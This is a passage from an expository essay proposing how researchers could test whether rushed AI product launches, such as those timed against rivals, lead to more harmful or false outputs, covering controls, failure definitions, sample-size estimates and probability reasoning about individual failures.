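As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare AI developers' testing time, release intervals or rivals' launch dates with how often their products later failed. The public evidence is mainly claims about particular launches, such as the allegation that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week.

A study could use each launch of a new product, new model or major update as its unit of analysis. Researchers would list every launch from the companies' release notes before looking up which ones went wrong.

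The number of days of testing could be a badly misleading measure of pressure. A troubled product often gets extra tests and a delay, as Deep Space 1 did, so long testing may be a sign of trouble. It would be better to compare the testing a team planned with what it completed, including the number of testers and any tests it dropped. Outsiders lack these records, but they can see whether a company launched within, say, two weeks of a competing product, or on the date of its own annual conference. Such dates are less likely to depend on whether the product was ready. Researchers should still record how new and complicated each product was, as Bearden did for spacecraft.

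Each rushed launch would need a control, ideally an unhurried launch of a similar product by the same company within a year or so. The company's general culture could not then easily explain a difference between the two launches.

The researchers would also have to define a failure in advance. They could count any harmful or seriously false output that is reported within 90 days of launch and that the company confirms or others can reproduce. People who do not know which launches were rushed should decide what qualifies. The count depends on how much a product is used, so the researchers would divide by the number of users or queries where companies disclose it. It also depends on the press, which may watch more closely when two rivals launch in the same week.

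For that reason, the study needs a second outcome that doesn't depend on users or reporters. The researchers could give every product of a given type the same few thousand requests on its launch day, and have judges grade the answers without seeing the company's name. Every product would then have equal exposure. The requests should include ordinary questions, unusual questions and attacks.

If 10% of unhurried launches fail and 20% of rushed ones do, researchers would need about 200 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Eight companies with 12 launches a year each would take more than four years to produce 400 launches. Researchers would get an answer sooner by using the graded requests, because these give a failure rate for each launch instead of a single yes or no.

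| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Rushed launches do worse on both outcomes | Release pressure |
| Rushed launches have more reported failures but similar graded answers | Press attention or greater exposure |
| Both kinds do equally badly, on requests that the companies' tests left out | An evaluation gap |
| The difference disappears among equally complicated products | Difficulty of the product |

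The last three results would count against the release-pressure hypothesis. The clearest evidence against it would be a large study in which rushed and unhurried launches had nearly the same failure rate, with a margin of error small enough to exclude an important difference. A study of 20 launches that found no difference would hardly count, since it could easily miss a doubling of the risk. Supporters of the hypothesis should also say beforehand which launches were rushed. If they decide that a launch must have been rushed because it failed, no result could prove them wrong.

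### From a general effect to a particular launch

Even a reliable general finding could not establish that haste caused a particular failure. Suppose the corrected drug figures reflect only the effect of deadlines. Near-deadline drugs then had severe problems 15% of the time instead of 5%, so a slower review would have prevented about two in three of those problems, but nobody could tell from the figures which ones.

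Outsiders also often do not know whether an AI product's launch was rushed. Suppose that half of a company's launches are rushed, and that rushing raises the chance of failure from 10% to 20%. After a failure, the probability that the launch was rushed rises from 50% to 67%. But half of the failures among rushed launches would have happened anyway, so the probability that haste caused the failure is only about 33%. If a reporter establishes that the launch was rushed, that probability rises to 50%.

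These are starting probabilities, and evidence about the launch can change them a great deal. A document eight times as likely to exist if haste made the difference than if it didn't would raise a probability of 33% to 80%. The best such document would show that the team had planned a test, dropped it to meet the launch date, and would have caught the fault by running it. For Gemini's pictures, it could record a canceled test of historical prompts. Haste is harder to blame for the hostile message, because Google had had months since the launch to keep testing the chatbot.
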